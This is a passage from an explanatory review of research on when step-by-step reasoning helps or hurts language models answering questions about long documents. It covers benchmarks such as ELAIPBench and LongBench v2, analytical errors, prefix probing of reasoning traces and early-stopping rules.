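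The models probably read selectively in both sets of runs, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of a model that gets the full text in one prompt. Belcak and colleagues say the models behind the first pair of scores received the whole document, but GPT-5.6 Sol took in only 9.1 million tokens of new text over the whole test, while the documents contain roughly 70 million.

As on ELAIPBench, the software around a model affects its score. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, O'Connor (2026) ran GPT-5.4 on LongBench v2 in two such systems, both at medium reasoning effort. The model scored 67.5% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's tool for running models as agents, and 61.0% in O'Connor's own experimental system.

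Neither study compared thinking on with thinking off. Nor did SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which tests a large model from the South Korean telecom company against three rivals, all with thinking on. The report scores the models on the full LongBench v2 and on a version without the items that contain Chinese characters, which Japanese also uses. Bai and colleagues describe the test as entirely English, but SK Telecom found these characters in 87 of the 503 items, in passages, code comments and glossary entries. Removing those items leaves 416.

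| Model | All 503 questions | Filtered 416 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.6% | 64.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.8% | 63.2% |
| A.X K2 | 62.2% | 63.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 61.4% | 61.3% |

SK Telecom put the filtered scores in the main text because they fit the stated English-only design. It also published the full scores because the filter changes the ranking, moving A.X K2 from third place to second and raising only that model's score. Judging by the percentages, A.X K2 got about 47 of the 87 removed items right, while Qwen3.5 and GLM-5.1 each got about 58. This could be because A.X K2 is weaker in Chinese, which made up only about 1% of its main training text.

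The filter also changes the mix of tasks. It removes 40% of the questions about computer code and none of those about long dialogues, and a larger share of the 416 remaining questions is in English. The top three models are within 2.4 points of one another on the full set, and a single score on 503 questions has a standard error of about two points, so their ranking means little on either version. The main thing to check when comparing LongBench v2 scores is whether they come from the same set of questions.

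### Other results from 2026

Several studies from 2026 switched thinking on and off for questions about long texts, and thinking generally raised accuracy. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) tested models that read documents as page images and allowed them 8,000 tokens of reasoning. Thinking raised accuracy by about four to six points in five of six set-ups and made no statistically significant difference in the sixth. It helped more when the model received every page (6.4 points for Qwen3.5-9B) than when a search tool had already picked out the relevant ones (2.0 points). This suggests that thinking helps partly because the model uses it to search the document.

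*Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (2026) tested Qwen3-30B and Gemini 2.5 on text that arrives in successive chunks. Thinking improved overall accuracy. The gain was largest, at 15.4%, on questions that require linking several facts, and was 8.0% on questions that require keeping a single count.

Thinking first can greatly raise accuracy on artificial tasks that are hard to do in one step. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), a Qwen model had to find the record at a given position in a long list. It succeeded 13% of the time without thinking and 98% with it. Most questions about contracts or papers don't require this sort of counting, so the result is a poor guide to how much thinking would help with them.

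*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) examined questions over several documents where DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking. In 38.4% of these cases, the model without thinking had failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in 27.7% it had missed the most relevant document. The remaining 33.9% had no clear explanation. This sample has the opposite limitation to ELAIPBench's error analysis. It contains only cases where thinking helped, so it can't show how often thinking hurt.

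Thinking can lower the accuracy of even a fairly recent model. *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters in text, found that Qwen3.6-27B did better without thinking when given one worked example. The suggested reason is that these tasks were already nearly solved, so extra reasoning mostly added chances to make mistakes. Gemma4-31B did about equally well with or without thinking on four such tasks. None of these tasks involves understanding a document.

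Most evidence on newer models from the largest companies comes from other kinds of task. In *AstroAlertBench*, thinking raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 by 7 to 12 points. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) varied how much models reasoned when identifying a word's meaning in context. Moving from low effort to the highest setting raised GPT-5.5 from 95.0% to 95.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 from 93.7% to 94.6%. GPT-5 Nano, a much weaker model, rose from 77.0% to 84.3%. As on the LSAT, the stronger models had little room to improve, with scores already near the maximum.

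Clean comparisons of accuracy with and without thinking are also becoming harder to run, because some new models don't let users turn thinking off. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 has no such option on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) describes a model that returned an error when the researchers tried to disable thinking, while Claude Opus 4.8 accepted the same request. Leaving the setting out of a request doesn't reliably turn thinking off, since a Claude Sonnet model reasoned in 140 of 150 calls that omitted it.

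Enabling thinking doesn't guarantee that a model will reason much. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* tested models by showing them only the answer options, and a Claude Sonnet model with thinking enabled produced just 59 tokens out of an allowed 2,000. Studies should therefore report how many reasoning tokens the model used in each condition.

### Why ELAIPBench points the other way

ELAIPBench differs from these tests in several ways, and the existing data can rule out only some of the possible explanations.

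Step-by-step reasoning can raise a model's accuracy on one test and lower it on another, so the age of the models is not the main cause of the mixed results. Llama 3.3 70B lost accuracy on ELAIPBench when it reasoned step by step, but Bai and colleagues found that a similar prompt raised its score on LongBench v2 from 29.8% to 36.2%. Newer models might handle ELAIPBench better, but that wouldn't explain why Llama's results differ between the two tests.

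Document length doesn't explain the difference in results either. Thinking helped on LSAT passages of a few paragraphs and on documents of more than 128,000 words. ELAIPBench's papers fall between these lengths, at about 15,000 tokens, and would belong to LongBench v2's shortest group, the one in which the Qwen3 models gained most from thinking.

Faulty answer keys can explain some of ELAIPBench's low scores but not the drop from step-by-step prompting. Nearly all of that drop was on moderate questions, where a human verifier had independently arrived at the keyed answer. Bad keys could still hide a benefit on the hard questions, because a model that switches from a wrong answer to the right one gets no credit if the key is wrong. LongBench v2 seems to have fewer such problems. Its creators rechecked 70 questions and found 68 completely correct, which suggests an error rate of about 3%, although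 with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 10%.

Output limits may still explain the poor results of some reasoning models, and results on LongBench v2 make this more plausible. QwQ-32B did far worse than Qwen3-32B on ELAIPBench's easy questions, but on LongBench v2 it scored 48.9%, almost the same as Qwen3-32B with thinking on. A model that does well on long documents shouldn't fail so badly on easy questions about shorter ones, so something about the ELAIPBench set-up probably hurt it. A study can settle this by counting unreadable answers and outputs that hit the limit. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* reports that, with thinking on, 12 of Gemma's 300 retrieval answers were unreadable and one output hit the limit. However, an output limit is unlikely to explain DeepSeek-V3's drop in accuracy.

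The multi-answer format is the best remaining explanation for most of the disagreement. The LSAT and LongBench v2 have only single-answer questions, while most of ELAIPBench's are multi-answer. Thinking lowered the scores of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 only on the multi-answer questions. GPT-5 scored higher with thinking on ELAIPBench's single-answer questions, as it did on the LSAT.

The format can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because Llama 3.3 70B did worse on both types of question. The evidence for this explanation also comes from a single benchmark, in which multi-answer questions may differ from single-answer ones in other ways, such as how much of the paper they draw on. A direct test would give a model each multi-answer question in its original form and as four separate true-or-false questions, with thinking on and off and a generous output limit. If thinking lowers accuracy only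 in the original form, the model is having trouble assembling the exact set of options. If thinking also lowers accuracy on the separate questions, the model is misjudging the paper itself.

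## Analytical error: a wrong reading that is never corrected

Dai and colleagues illustrate analytical error with a trace from DeepSeek-R1, which analyses the question wrongly at the start and soon settles on a wrong conclusion. An explanation of such an error has to cover both why the model goes wrong and why it doesn't correct the mistake later in the trace.

### Where an analysis can go wrong

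Answering a question about a document takes up to four steps. The model has to find the relevant passages, read each one correctly, combine them if the question needs more than one, and judge every option against the result. Suppose the coffee trial filled a 40-page report, with the two averages in a table and the remark about unrecorded sleep in a section on limitations. The model could then fail in several ways:

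- It misses the section on limitations, so it has no reason to reject the option that coffee shortened total sleep.
- It finds the table but reads the 32 minutes as the delay.
- It reads both averages correctly but subtracts figures that belong to different groups of volunteers.
- It works out the 12 minutes and then accepts an option saying that coffee delayed sleep by 12 minutes in every volunteer, although 12 is only an average.

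Dai and colleagues put all of these in one category. The distinction matters for fixing the problem because a search tool can help a model that missed a passage but not one that misread it.

### Options that are partly true

A sample question from ELAIPBench shows how convincing a partly true distractor can be. The question is about a paper on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training data from a model. The paper's hypothesis is that removing poisoned data requires changing the model in a direction at right angles to the one that training on clean data produces. A distractor says that the researchers tested this by measuring the cosine similarity of the two directions and found a value close to 1. That result would refute the hypothesis, because directions at right angles have a cosine similarity of 0 and a value of 1 means they are parallel. But the distractor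 names the correct hypothesis and a sensible way to test it, so a model looking for support in the paper is likely to find plenty.

Liu, Rao and colleagues (*When Verification Fails*, 2026) tested whether models wrongly accept this kind of statement. They suspected that models often check only the most prominent condition in a claim, usually one that a single sentence or table cell can confirm, and accept the whole claim if that condition holds. Ordinary tests can't detect this shortcut because their false claims typically make the most prominent condition false, for example by changing a number, so a model that checks nothing else still rejects them.

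Liu and colleagues therefore built false claims in which the prominent parts were true. They started from true claims in three existing data sets, covering clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts. For each claim, GPT-5-mini drew five simple observations from the evidence, combined them into three intermediate statements, and combined those into three broader conclusions. It then corrupted one statement or conclusion, for example by overgeneralizing it, and produced a false claim that left the simple observations intact. Human checkers removed claims that were ambiguous or accidentally true, leaving about 200 per data set.

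A similar error about the coffee trial would be to report correctly that volunteers took 32 minutes to fall asleep after coffee and 20 minutes after decaf, but wrongly conclude that coffee doubled the time.

The table shows results on the clinical trial reports for five of the study's eight commercial models. "Subtle" claims are the new ones.

| Model | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | Subtle false claims rejected |
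|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 91.6% | 86.2% |
| o4-mini | 86.1% | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.1% | 86.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 85.1% | 73.4% |

All eight models did worse on the subtle claims in all three data sets. The drop ranged from 2.0 points (GPT-5.4 on tables) to 26.7 points (Gemini 3.0 Flash on charts) and averaged about 10 points. Larger models also did worse. Qwen3-32B, for example, rejected 93.6% of the ordinary false claims about clinical trials but 73.4% of the subtle ones.

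With 200 claims of each kind, a drop of a few points in any single case could be chance, but drops in all 24 cases are unlikely to be. The shortcut may not explain the whole drop. Models also accepted more true claims when those had the same multi-part structure, so they may be more inclined to accept elaborate claims, true or false.

In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the models the relevant simple observations along with the source, but this did not consistently improve accuracy. Adding the intermediate statements helped somewhat. Adding the broader conclusions brought accuracy close to the maximum on trial reports and tables, though by then the models only had to detect that the claim contradicted a conclusion they had been given. The main difficulty therefore seems to be combining facts, at least when the source is fairly short, though finding them could matter more in a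 long paper.

Multi-answer questions are especially vulnerable to this weakness because the model has to accept or reject each option separately. On a single-answer question, it can compare the options, and a partly true distractor causes an error only if it looks better than the correct option. If a question had two correct options and two partly true distractors, and Gemini 3.0 Flash judged them independently at the rates in the table, it would select the exact set about 40% of the time. With two ordinary false options instead of the partly true ones, it would do so 56% of the time.

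### Questions that need several documents

Combining evidence is harder when it sits in different documents. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues, 2025) examines how reasoning models fail at this. One of its examples asks why the founder of the fashion line Versus died. One document identifies the founder as Gianni Versace, and another says Versace was shot. Each move to a new document is a "hop", so this question needs two.

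The researchers gave 240 questions from three existing data sets to six models: DeepSeek-R1, four smaller models trained on its outputs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They coded all 1,440 responses by hand and kept 1,080 after removing questions whose documents didn't contain the answer. Their first coding scheme had four loose labels, such as "overthinking" and "faulty", and coders struggled to apply them consistently. Agreement improved as they revised the scheme, which ended with seven categories:

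| Category | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Right number of hops, all correct | Follows the required path |
| Right number of hops, some wrong | Uses a wrong document, entity or relation |
| Too few hops, all correct | Stops before it has everything it needs |
| Too few hops, some wrong | Leaves out a hop and gets another wrong |
| Too many hops, trailing | Completes the required hops, then adds irrelevant ones |
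| Too many hops, early | Adds irrelevant hops before or between the required ones |
| Misread question | Sets out to answer a different question |

Coders also marked whether a response covered all the necessary documents and whether it "overthought" by adding useless detail or checking the same thing more than twice.

Taking too many hops was the most common failure across models and data sets, and it got worse as questions required more hops. On four-hop questions, early irrelevant hops appeared in 45% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's responses and 73% of the smallest Qwen-based model's. The smallest Llama-based model followed a fully correct path on 53% of two-hop questions but only 9% of four-hop ones. Overthinking was most common on MuSiQue, the hardest data set, at 37% to 62% depending on the model. Those percentages appear to be based on only about 60 questions per model, so differences of ten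 points between models could easily be due to chance.

Yadav and colleagues found that responses with early irrelevant hops were wrong more often than responses with trailing ones, and concluded that early irrelevant hops are more disruptive. That is plausible, but their definitions guarantee some of the difference. A response counts as "trailing" only if the model has already completed every required hop, while an "early" response may contain required hops that are incomplete or wrong. Hard questions could also cause both the irrelevant hops and the wrong answers. The study is therefore stronger evidence that models make irrelevant hops than that these hops cause wrong answers.

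These questions had no answer options, and adding them could strengthen or weaken the pattern. Options indicate what to look for, but four options also give the model four things to investigate. On the study's comparison questions, models often explored both sides when one would have been enough, so they may also investigate more options than they need to.

### Why a wrong first reading can persist

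A language model writes each word on the basis of everything before it, including its own earlier reasoning. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) describes a possible result it calls "hypothesis lock-in", in which the model's first guess makes supporting text more likely and contradicting text less likely. This account is idealized, and a model can still write "Wait" and change course, so the practical question is how often that happens.

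Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, measured how a wrong first step affects the final answer, using two small reasoning models on competition mathematics. They defined the first step as everything before the first "Alternatively" and forced an answer at that point. When this early answer was wrong, final accuracy was about 40% lower on average. The pattern held for both easy and difficult questions.

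They then planted errors to test cause and effect. They started the trace with a nearly complete correct solution, without the sentences that stated the answer outright. In a second version, they changed the remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or 10. Both models had to continue from the word "Alternatively". The change cut the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 94.8% to 28.5% and Qwen3-8B's from 71.4% to 37.0%.

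This shows that an early mistake can cause a wrong final answer, but it probably overstates the effect of an ordinary mistake. The planted text was a finished solution with one wrong number, which gives a model little reason to start again. Eight models lost at most 11.4% on a separate set of questions that Liao and colleagues built with flawed first steps.

Other researchers have tracked answers through whole traces by prefix probing, in which they cut a trace off at successive points and force an answer at each one. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* applied this to Qwen3 and gpt-oss models. On four-option questions, the forced answer stayed the same from before any reasoning to the end in 50% to 68% of traces, and 35% to 47% of the reasoning tokens came after the last change. On questions with a numerical answer, the forced answer never changed in 8% to 31% of traces.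 Options may make early commitment more common, since the model can pick a plausible letter before it has worked anything out. However, the questions came without documents, so some of the early answers may have come from the models' prior knowledge.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that a model often settles on its answer in a single sentence of its reasoning. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on a set of mathematics problems, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The jump came after 13% to 23% of the trace in a Gemma 4 model and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. Models often questioned or rechecked the answer afterwards, but this had almost no effect on it. Similarly, *First Try Matters* (2025) found that most rechecking repeats the first candidate answer.

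If a model commits early to the right answer, the text that follows only takes extra time. Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which reasoning had clearly improved the output, so their results mostly describe answers that turned out well.

The best figure for wrong answers comes from questions about images. In *The Image Still Has a Say*, Pan, Xu and Shen (2026) took multiple-choice questions that the vision model Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered wrongly and scored the options at five points in each trace. In 33.8% of these errors, the wrong option had taken the lead by the midpoint and kept it. The other two thirds or so hadn't settled by then. If document questions are similar, early commitment explains some analytical errors, but many have other causes, such as a mistake late in the comparison of options.

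When a model commits to an answer early, more reasoning may not correct it, even if the decisive fact is in the prompt. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports 210 runs of one question about whether to walk or drive. In these runs, 95% of the committed answers were wrong, and thinking barely helped.

### Problems with several solutions

Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* that longer reasoning helps models find all the correct answers to a question that has several, as one would expect if models commit too early. Their benchmark, MuSoBench, has two tasks. The model lists every course timetable that satisfies a set of constraints in one, and every subset of some numbers that adds up to a target in the other.

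Guan and colleagues compared ordinary models, prompted to think step by step, with reasoning models. The ordinary models found few of the solutions but expressed high confidence that they had found them all. In the timetable task, each ordinary model's stated confidence differed from the share of solutions it found by more than 78 points on average. Guan and colleagues call this "reasoning overconfidence". It is a form of miscalibration, a mismatch between a model's stated confidence and its performance, and is unrelated to the reliance on prior knowledge that Dai and colleagues call overconfidence. The reasoning models found more solutions and were better calibrated.

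To explain this, Guan and colleagues propose a "cognitive rigidity" hypothesis, which is that the model settles too early on a narrow set of lines of reasoning. They measured how widely Qwen3-8B spreads its attention over the preceding text. When the model reasoned at length, its attention was more spread out in the middle layers and less spread out in the deepest layers. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because the model produces different text when it reasons at length, and that alone could change its attention. A simpler test supports the hypothesis more directly. When the researchers added "Wait, there may be other solutions" after an ordinary model's first answer, the model found more correct solutions, and a larger share of its solutions were correct.

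Long reasoning reduced the problem but did not remove it. Qwen3-8B with thinking on still found only about 10% of the valid timetables and 21% of the valid subsets. The rate at which models discovered further correct solutions never exceeded about 3%.

These results seem to conflict with those from ELAIPBench, where written reasoning lowered most models' multi-answer scores. Differences in scoring explain part of the conflict. MuSoBench mainly measures recall, the share of correct solutions that the model finds. If a model keeps exploring and adds a wrong option to a correct set, its recall doesn't change, but it loses all credit under ELAIPBench's exact-set scoring.

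Long reasoning also raised the share of listed solutions that were correct, so scoring can't be the whole explanation. A more basic difference between the tasks is that a model can check a subset by adding up the numbers, but it can't calculate whether an option fairly describes a paper. MuSoBench also rewards search, while a multiple-choice question already lists every candidate and the model has to reject the wrong ones. Further exploration probably helps more when a model has overlooked an answer than when it can't tell a correct option from a partly true one.

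Longer reasoning also had a drawback on MuSoBench. On the timetable task, o4-mini kept only 10% of its earlier correct solutions, while GPT-4o-mini, a non-reasoning model, kept 34%.

### Possible remedies

To help the model find relevant passages, Dai and colleagues divided each paper into passages of about 512 tokens and added to the prompt the five that best matched the question. Accuracy fell whether they chose passages by shared words or by similarity of meaning. The researchers blame the search methods, which couldn't reliably find the evidence needed to judge the options.

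The result is limited evidence about retrieval in general. The prompt described the passages as extra material to consult alongside the original paper, so the experiment didn't test whether a model does better when given a few passages instead of a long document. The question writers had also avoided questions that a simple search could answer. Even perfect retrieval might not have helped much, since the models that Liu and colleagues tested improved little when given the right facts.

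Dai and colleagues also searched the web for each question and paper title and gave the models the five most relevant pages. Models including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved modestly at best. Nearly all the pages were other research papers, so the models had several difficult documents to read instead of one.

Judging options one at a time, and checking each assertion within them, may not help a model tell partly true distractors from correct answers. Liu and colleagues tested a similar method on Gemini 3.0 Flash. They told it to list the parts of a claim and accept the claim only if the source supported every part. The model rejected more of the subtle false claims but also more true ones, so the instructions made it stricter without making it better at telling the two apart.

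Differences between models can have the same cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected far more subtle false claims than Gemini 3.0 Flash but accepted fewer true ones. When those two rates are averaged, the models are within two points on all three data sets. Ability does vary, though. GPT-5.4 averaged higher than both models on every data set, and GPT-4o-mini averaged much lower.

On a multiple-choice question, then, a stricter prompt will help a model that tends to select too many options and hurt one that already selects too few. Itemizing may still help a human reader see which part of an option the model never checked.

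Having the model return to the source just before it answers is perhaps the most promising idea, although the evidence comes from images. Pan and colleagues found that the image often still supported the correct option after the written reasoning had reached a wrong one. They measured this by replacing the image with a blank, blurred or unrelated one and seeing how much each option's score changed. They then kept the reasoning and changed only the answer step, shifting some of the model's attention from its own text to the relevant parts of the image.

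The method raised accuracy in all 30 combinations of model and task, by an average of 2.6 points. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it corrected 7% to 18% of wrong answers, depending on the benchmark, and changed only 1% to 3% of right answers to wrong ones.

Users of commercial models can't adjust the model's attention in this way. The nearest equivalent is to ask the model to reread the relevant passage before it answers, which may work less well because the earlier reasoning still has its full influence. Starting a new conversation with only the document and the question removes that influence but also discards anything the model had got right.

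## Harmful verification: a correct answer found and then discarded

A model that checks its answer can end up replacing it with a worse one. Dai and colleagues illustrate this with a trace from QwQ-32B. The question asks which of these are hyperparameters in the experiments of *IRCAN*:

- A. The threshold for neuron attribution scores
- B. The number of context-aware neurons identified
- C. The activation value
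- D. The enhancement strength

The answer key lists A, B and D, but QwQ-32B chose only B and D. The part of its trace about option A goes as follows:

1. The model finds that the paper sets the threshold to 10%. Since a person chose this value and no training process learned it, the model concludes that the threshold is a hyperparameter.
2. It writes "But wait" and turns to the part of the paper on hyperparameter tuning.
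3. It notes that the researchers fixed the threshold at 10%, and it now expects a hyperparameter to be something they tuned.
4. It decides that "maybe" A is not a hyperparameter in this context, and it leaves A out of its final answer.

The model found no new information about the threshold after it accepted A. It had the 10% figure from the start, and only its definition of a hyperparameter became stricter. A useful check would have found evidence that the first judgement was wrong, such as a passage saying that the system learns the threshold from data. Under exact-set scoring, the model got no credit for the question because it dropped A.

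The answer key is debatable, and the model rejected A before it had judged the other options. Prefix probing, which forces a model to answer at successive points in a trace, is one way to find out whether it ever had the complete answer.

### Prefix probing

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, used prefix probing to measure how often models lose a correct answer. They split a model's full reasoning trace at line breaks into n steps. For every i from 0 to n, they kept only the first i steps, added a sentence saying that the model had suddenly got the answer, and had the model complete the answer. At i = 0, the model answered without any written reasoning.

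If aᵢ is the forced answer after i steps and y is the correct answer, the measures are:

- **First correct point:** τ is the smallest i for which aᵢ = y. If the model is never right, τ is infinite.
- **Correctness at each point:** zᵢ = 1 if aᵢ = y, and 0 otherwise.
- **Harm in one trace:** h = 1 if τ is finite and zₙ = 0, and 0 otherwise.
- **Harm rate:** H = (sum of h over all questions) ÷ (number of questions).

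Caldarella and colleagues call traces with h = 1 "harmful overthinking". If a trace reaches the correct answer, continues and still ends correctly, they call the extra text "verbose overthinking".

Suppose a trace on the coffee question, where B is correct, has five steps and produces these forced answers:

| Steps kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | C | B | B | C | B | C |
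| zᵢ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first correct point is 1, and the trace counts as harmful because it ends on C. If a sixth step had returned to B, the trace would have counted only as verbose, despite all the changes of answer.

Harmful overthinking is broader than harmful verification, since the model may lose the correct answer during its first pass through the options, without rechecking anything. When interrupted and forced to answer, the model may also give an answer it never wrote in its trace and would not have given otherwise.

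The harm rate also leaves out improvements. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) count both positive flips (wrong to right) and negative flips (right to wrong) as a model gets more room to reason. These are rescues and harms within a single trace, and the coffee trace has two of each. As with other rescues and harms, the difference between the two totals determines the change in accuracy, so the harm rate can be high even when reasoning helps a great deal. The paper's flip counts are not usable, because the number of negative flips grows as the starting token budget rises. According to the caption, each row counts all flips from that budget up to the maximum, so the number should shrink.

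### How often models lose a correct answer

Caldarella and colleagues mainly tested five models that reason about images, on six benchmarks. The harm rate was 0.11 on multiple-choice questions and 0.24 on free-form questions. These may be shares of the questions that a model got right at some point, as described in the chart's caption, rather than shares of all questions, as in the formula for H.

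They also tested two text-only models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options and no document.

| Model | No reasoning | Full trace | Stopped at first correct point | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| InternS1 | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |

The third column is the share of questions that the model got right at any point in its trace. It always equals the full-trace accuracy plus the harm rate, so it adds no new information. Nobody could achieve the large gain it shows over full-trace accuracy, because stopping a trace at the first correct point requires already knowing the answer.

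Reasoning still helped both models. Qwen3's accuracy rose by 18.8 points, so positive flips outnumbered negative ones by about 19 per 100 questions.

Qwen3 had the correct answer at some point in half of the questions it ultimately got wrong, and InternS1 did in 57%. These figures, which come from prefix probing, are close to the "over half" that Dai and colleagues found by reading wrong answers from ELAIPBench. The two methods have different weaknesses, though, and the main weakness of prefix probing is that it counts lucky guesses.

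### Lucky hits

Prefix probing counts a trace as once correct if any forced answer is right, so each extra probe can raise the harm rate but never lower it. If a model makes five independent blind guesses among four options, it has a 76% chance (1 − 0.75⁵) of being right at least once.

Qwen3's traces on GPQA averaged about 125 steps, and each step was probed for an answer. These forced answers are far from independent, because neighbouring points share nearly all their text, and on 22% of the questions Qwen3 was never right. But even a few independent guesses per trace could produce rates close to those observed. If the models were only guessing on the questions they finally got wrong, two independent guesses before the final answer would make 44% of those traces right at some point, and three would make 58% right. The observed figures are 50% and 57%, so luck could explain most or all of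 the harm on GPQA. It may explain less than this, because wrong answers often come from an attractive distractor rather than from guessing.

Caldarella and colleagues reply that random changes of answer should be at least as harmful on multiple-choice questions, where it is easier to guess correctly, as on free-form ones, but they found that changes were less harmful on multiple-choice questions. They suggest that a model given options mostly verifies candidates, while a model without options has to explore and can more easily drift away from a correct answer.

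This is a good argument that luck doesn't explain the free-form result, since a model rarely guesses the right number. It is a weaker argument about multiple choice, because the free-form questions are different and may be harder or produce longer traces. A higher rate on them therefore doesn't show how much of the 0.11 is luck.

Caldarella and colleagues also repeated the measurement for one model on one benchmark, with three random seeds, two versions of the interrupting sentence and two programs for extracting answers. The ranking of questions by when the model first gave the correct answer stayed similar, which shows that the method is fairly stable. But this similarity could come mainly from easy questions that the model gets right immediately and hard ones that it never gets right, and lucky guesses could still be common on the questions in between.

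This problem would be smaller with multi-answer questions. On those in ELAIPBench, a blind guess finds the exact set of correct answers 10% of the time, so five independent guesses would include it 41% of the time. Researchers can also sample several answers at each point and count the model as correct only if most of them are right. That removes hits due to random sampling, though a model can still strongly favor the right letter for a bad reason.

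### Why models change a correct answer

Caldarella and colleagues examined 4,842 harmful traces from the models that reason about images. For each trace, another model, Qwen3.6-35B, compared the last correct point with the complete trace and classified the main error in between as visual, calculation or logical.

Calculation errors were not the most common kind for any combination of model and benchmark. Visual errors usually were on benchmarks that depend heavily on perception. In one example, a model correctly counts six missing bricks, then looks at the picture again, wrongly identifies two gaps on the right-hand side, and changes its answer to five. Its arithmetic is consistent with what it misread. A model could make a similar mistake when rereading a document.

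Logical errors, which include contradictions, irrelevant detours and unjustified changes of answer, were more common on several of the mathematical benchmarks. On one of these, MathVerse, they made up over half of the errors for four of the five models. In a question about a food web, a model first gave the correct answer, that krill would decrease if the gulls disappeared. It then switched to herring, although herring would increase according to its own explanation. QwQ-32B's reversal on option A would probably count as a logical error too.

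Qwen3.6-35B, which labeled the traces, was instructed to choose a category even for ambiguous cases, so it would still assign a cause to a trace that had been right only by luck. The sample also contains no text-only traces, so its proportions don't carry over to document questions.

### Stopping earlier

If extra reasoning spoils correct answers, one remedy is to stop sooner. Caldarella and colleagues tried this on the image questions by making the model answer after every step and ending the trace once the answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps.

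| Rule | Average steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 17.2 | 66.5% |
| Stop after five steps with the same answer | 8.9 | 64.3% |
| Stop after two steps with the same answer | 5.1 | 63.2% |

The rule made traces much shorter but less accurate. It applies to stable answers whether they are right or wrong, so it keeps the model from discarding some correct answers but cuts off other traces before the model has corrected itself. Since accuracy fell, the rule must have prevented more corrections than losses of correct answers.

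Caldarella and colleagues also report that the harm rate rose from 10.1% to 18.4% with the five-step rule and 14.1% with the two-step rule. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of harm. Accuracy plus the harm rate is the share of questions that the model got right at some point, and cutting traces short can't increase that share. Yet it rises from 76.6% without early stopping to 82.7% with the five-step rule. The accuracy figures are better evidence that the rule didn't help.

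In a larger study from October 2026, *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues estimate how much models could gain by stopping their reasoning at a better point. They tested six reasoning models on 963 questions, with 16 traces per question from each model. They cut each trace roughly every 256 tokens and sampled 16 answers at each cut. The best stopping point is the earliest one with the highest share of correct answers, and the loss is the drop in that share from there to the end of the trace.

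| Benchmark | Accuracy without thinking | Accuracy with full thinking | Average loss after best point (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 37.0% | 63.2% | 17.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 25.8% | 62.1% | 12.4 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 13.1% | 67.2% | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 69.1% | 94.6% | 1.8 |

On every benchmark, thinking added more accuracy than the models lost after the best point. These losses also had little to do with the amount of unnecessary text. On MATH-500, 79% of the thinking came after the best point but barely reduced accuracy.

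The 17 percentage points on GPQA overstate what a stopping rule could gain, because the researchers chose the best position in each trace after seeing which answers were correct. Suppose a model's true accuracy on a question is 50% throughout a trace. With 16 answers at each of 20 positions, some positions will score above 50% by chance, and the best will average about 73%. The trace would then seem to lose 23 percentage points after its best position, although the model's true accuracy never changed. GPQA traces had roughly 20 positions.

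This bias is largest when accuracy is near 50% and almost disappears when a model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, so it may account for part of the difference between GPQA and MATH-500. Taking more answers per point reduces the bias. Guan and colleagues found an average loss of 9.0 points over all four benchmarks using all 16 answers, and 11.1 when they recalculated it with only 4 of them. The loss would probably fall further with more than 16.

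Even a perfectly measured best point would be hard to find in practice, because a stopping rule doesn't have the answer key. Guan and colleagues calculated the highest accuracy that three kinds of rule could reach if they did have it:

- Choosing a separate stopping point for every trace would give about 81%, compared with 72% for full thinking.
- Setting one token limit per question, shared by its 16 traces, would give about 76%.
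- Choosing for each question only between full thinking and none would give about 73%.

So even a perfect choice of which questions to use thinking on would gain only about a point. Most of the possible gain depends on recognising when a particular trace has just reached a good answer, but luck also inflates the estimate most for this part of the gain. The study tested one existing method of each of the three kinds, and all fell short of these ceilings.

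### When checking helps

Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, distinguish two kinds of checking. In a local check, the model rechecks a step it has just taken and fixes it within the next few steps. In a whole-answer check, it reviews the solution after reaching a first answer. They used language models to label 1,260 traces on competition mathematics, GPQA and debating topics, and tested the labelling scheme on a smaller human-annotated set.

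Traces averaged 19.1 local checks and 6.1 whole-answer checks. Whole-answer checks mostly repeat the first answer, but local checks can fix errors. In one trace, a model puts the molecular weight of part of a compound at 31, then corrects it to 45.

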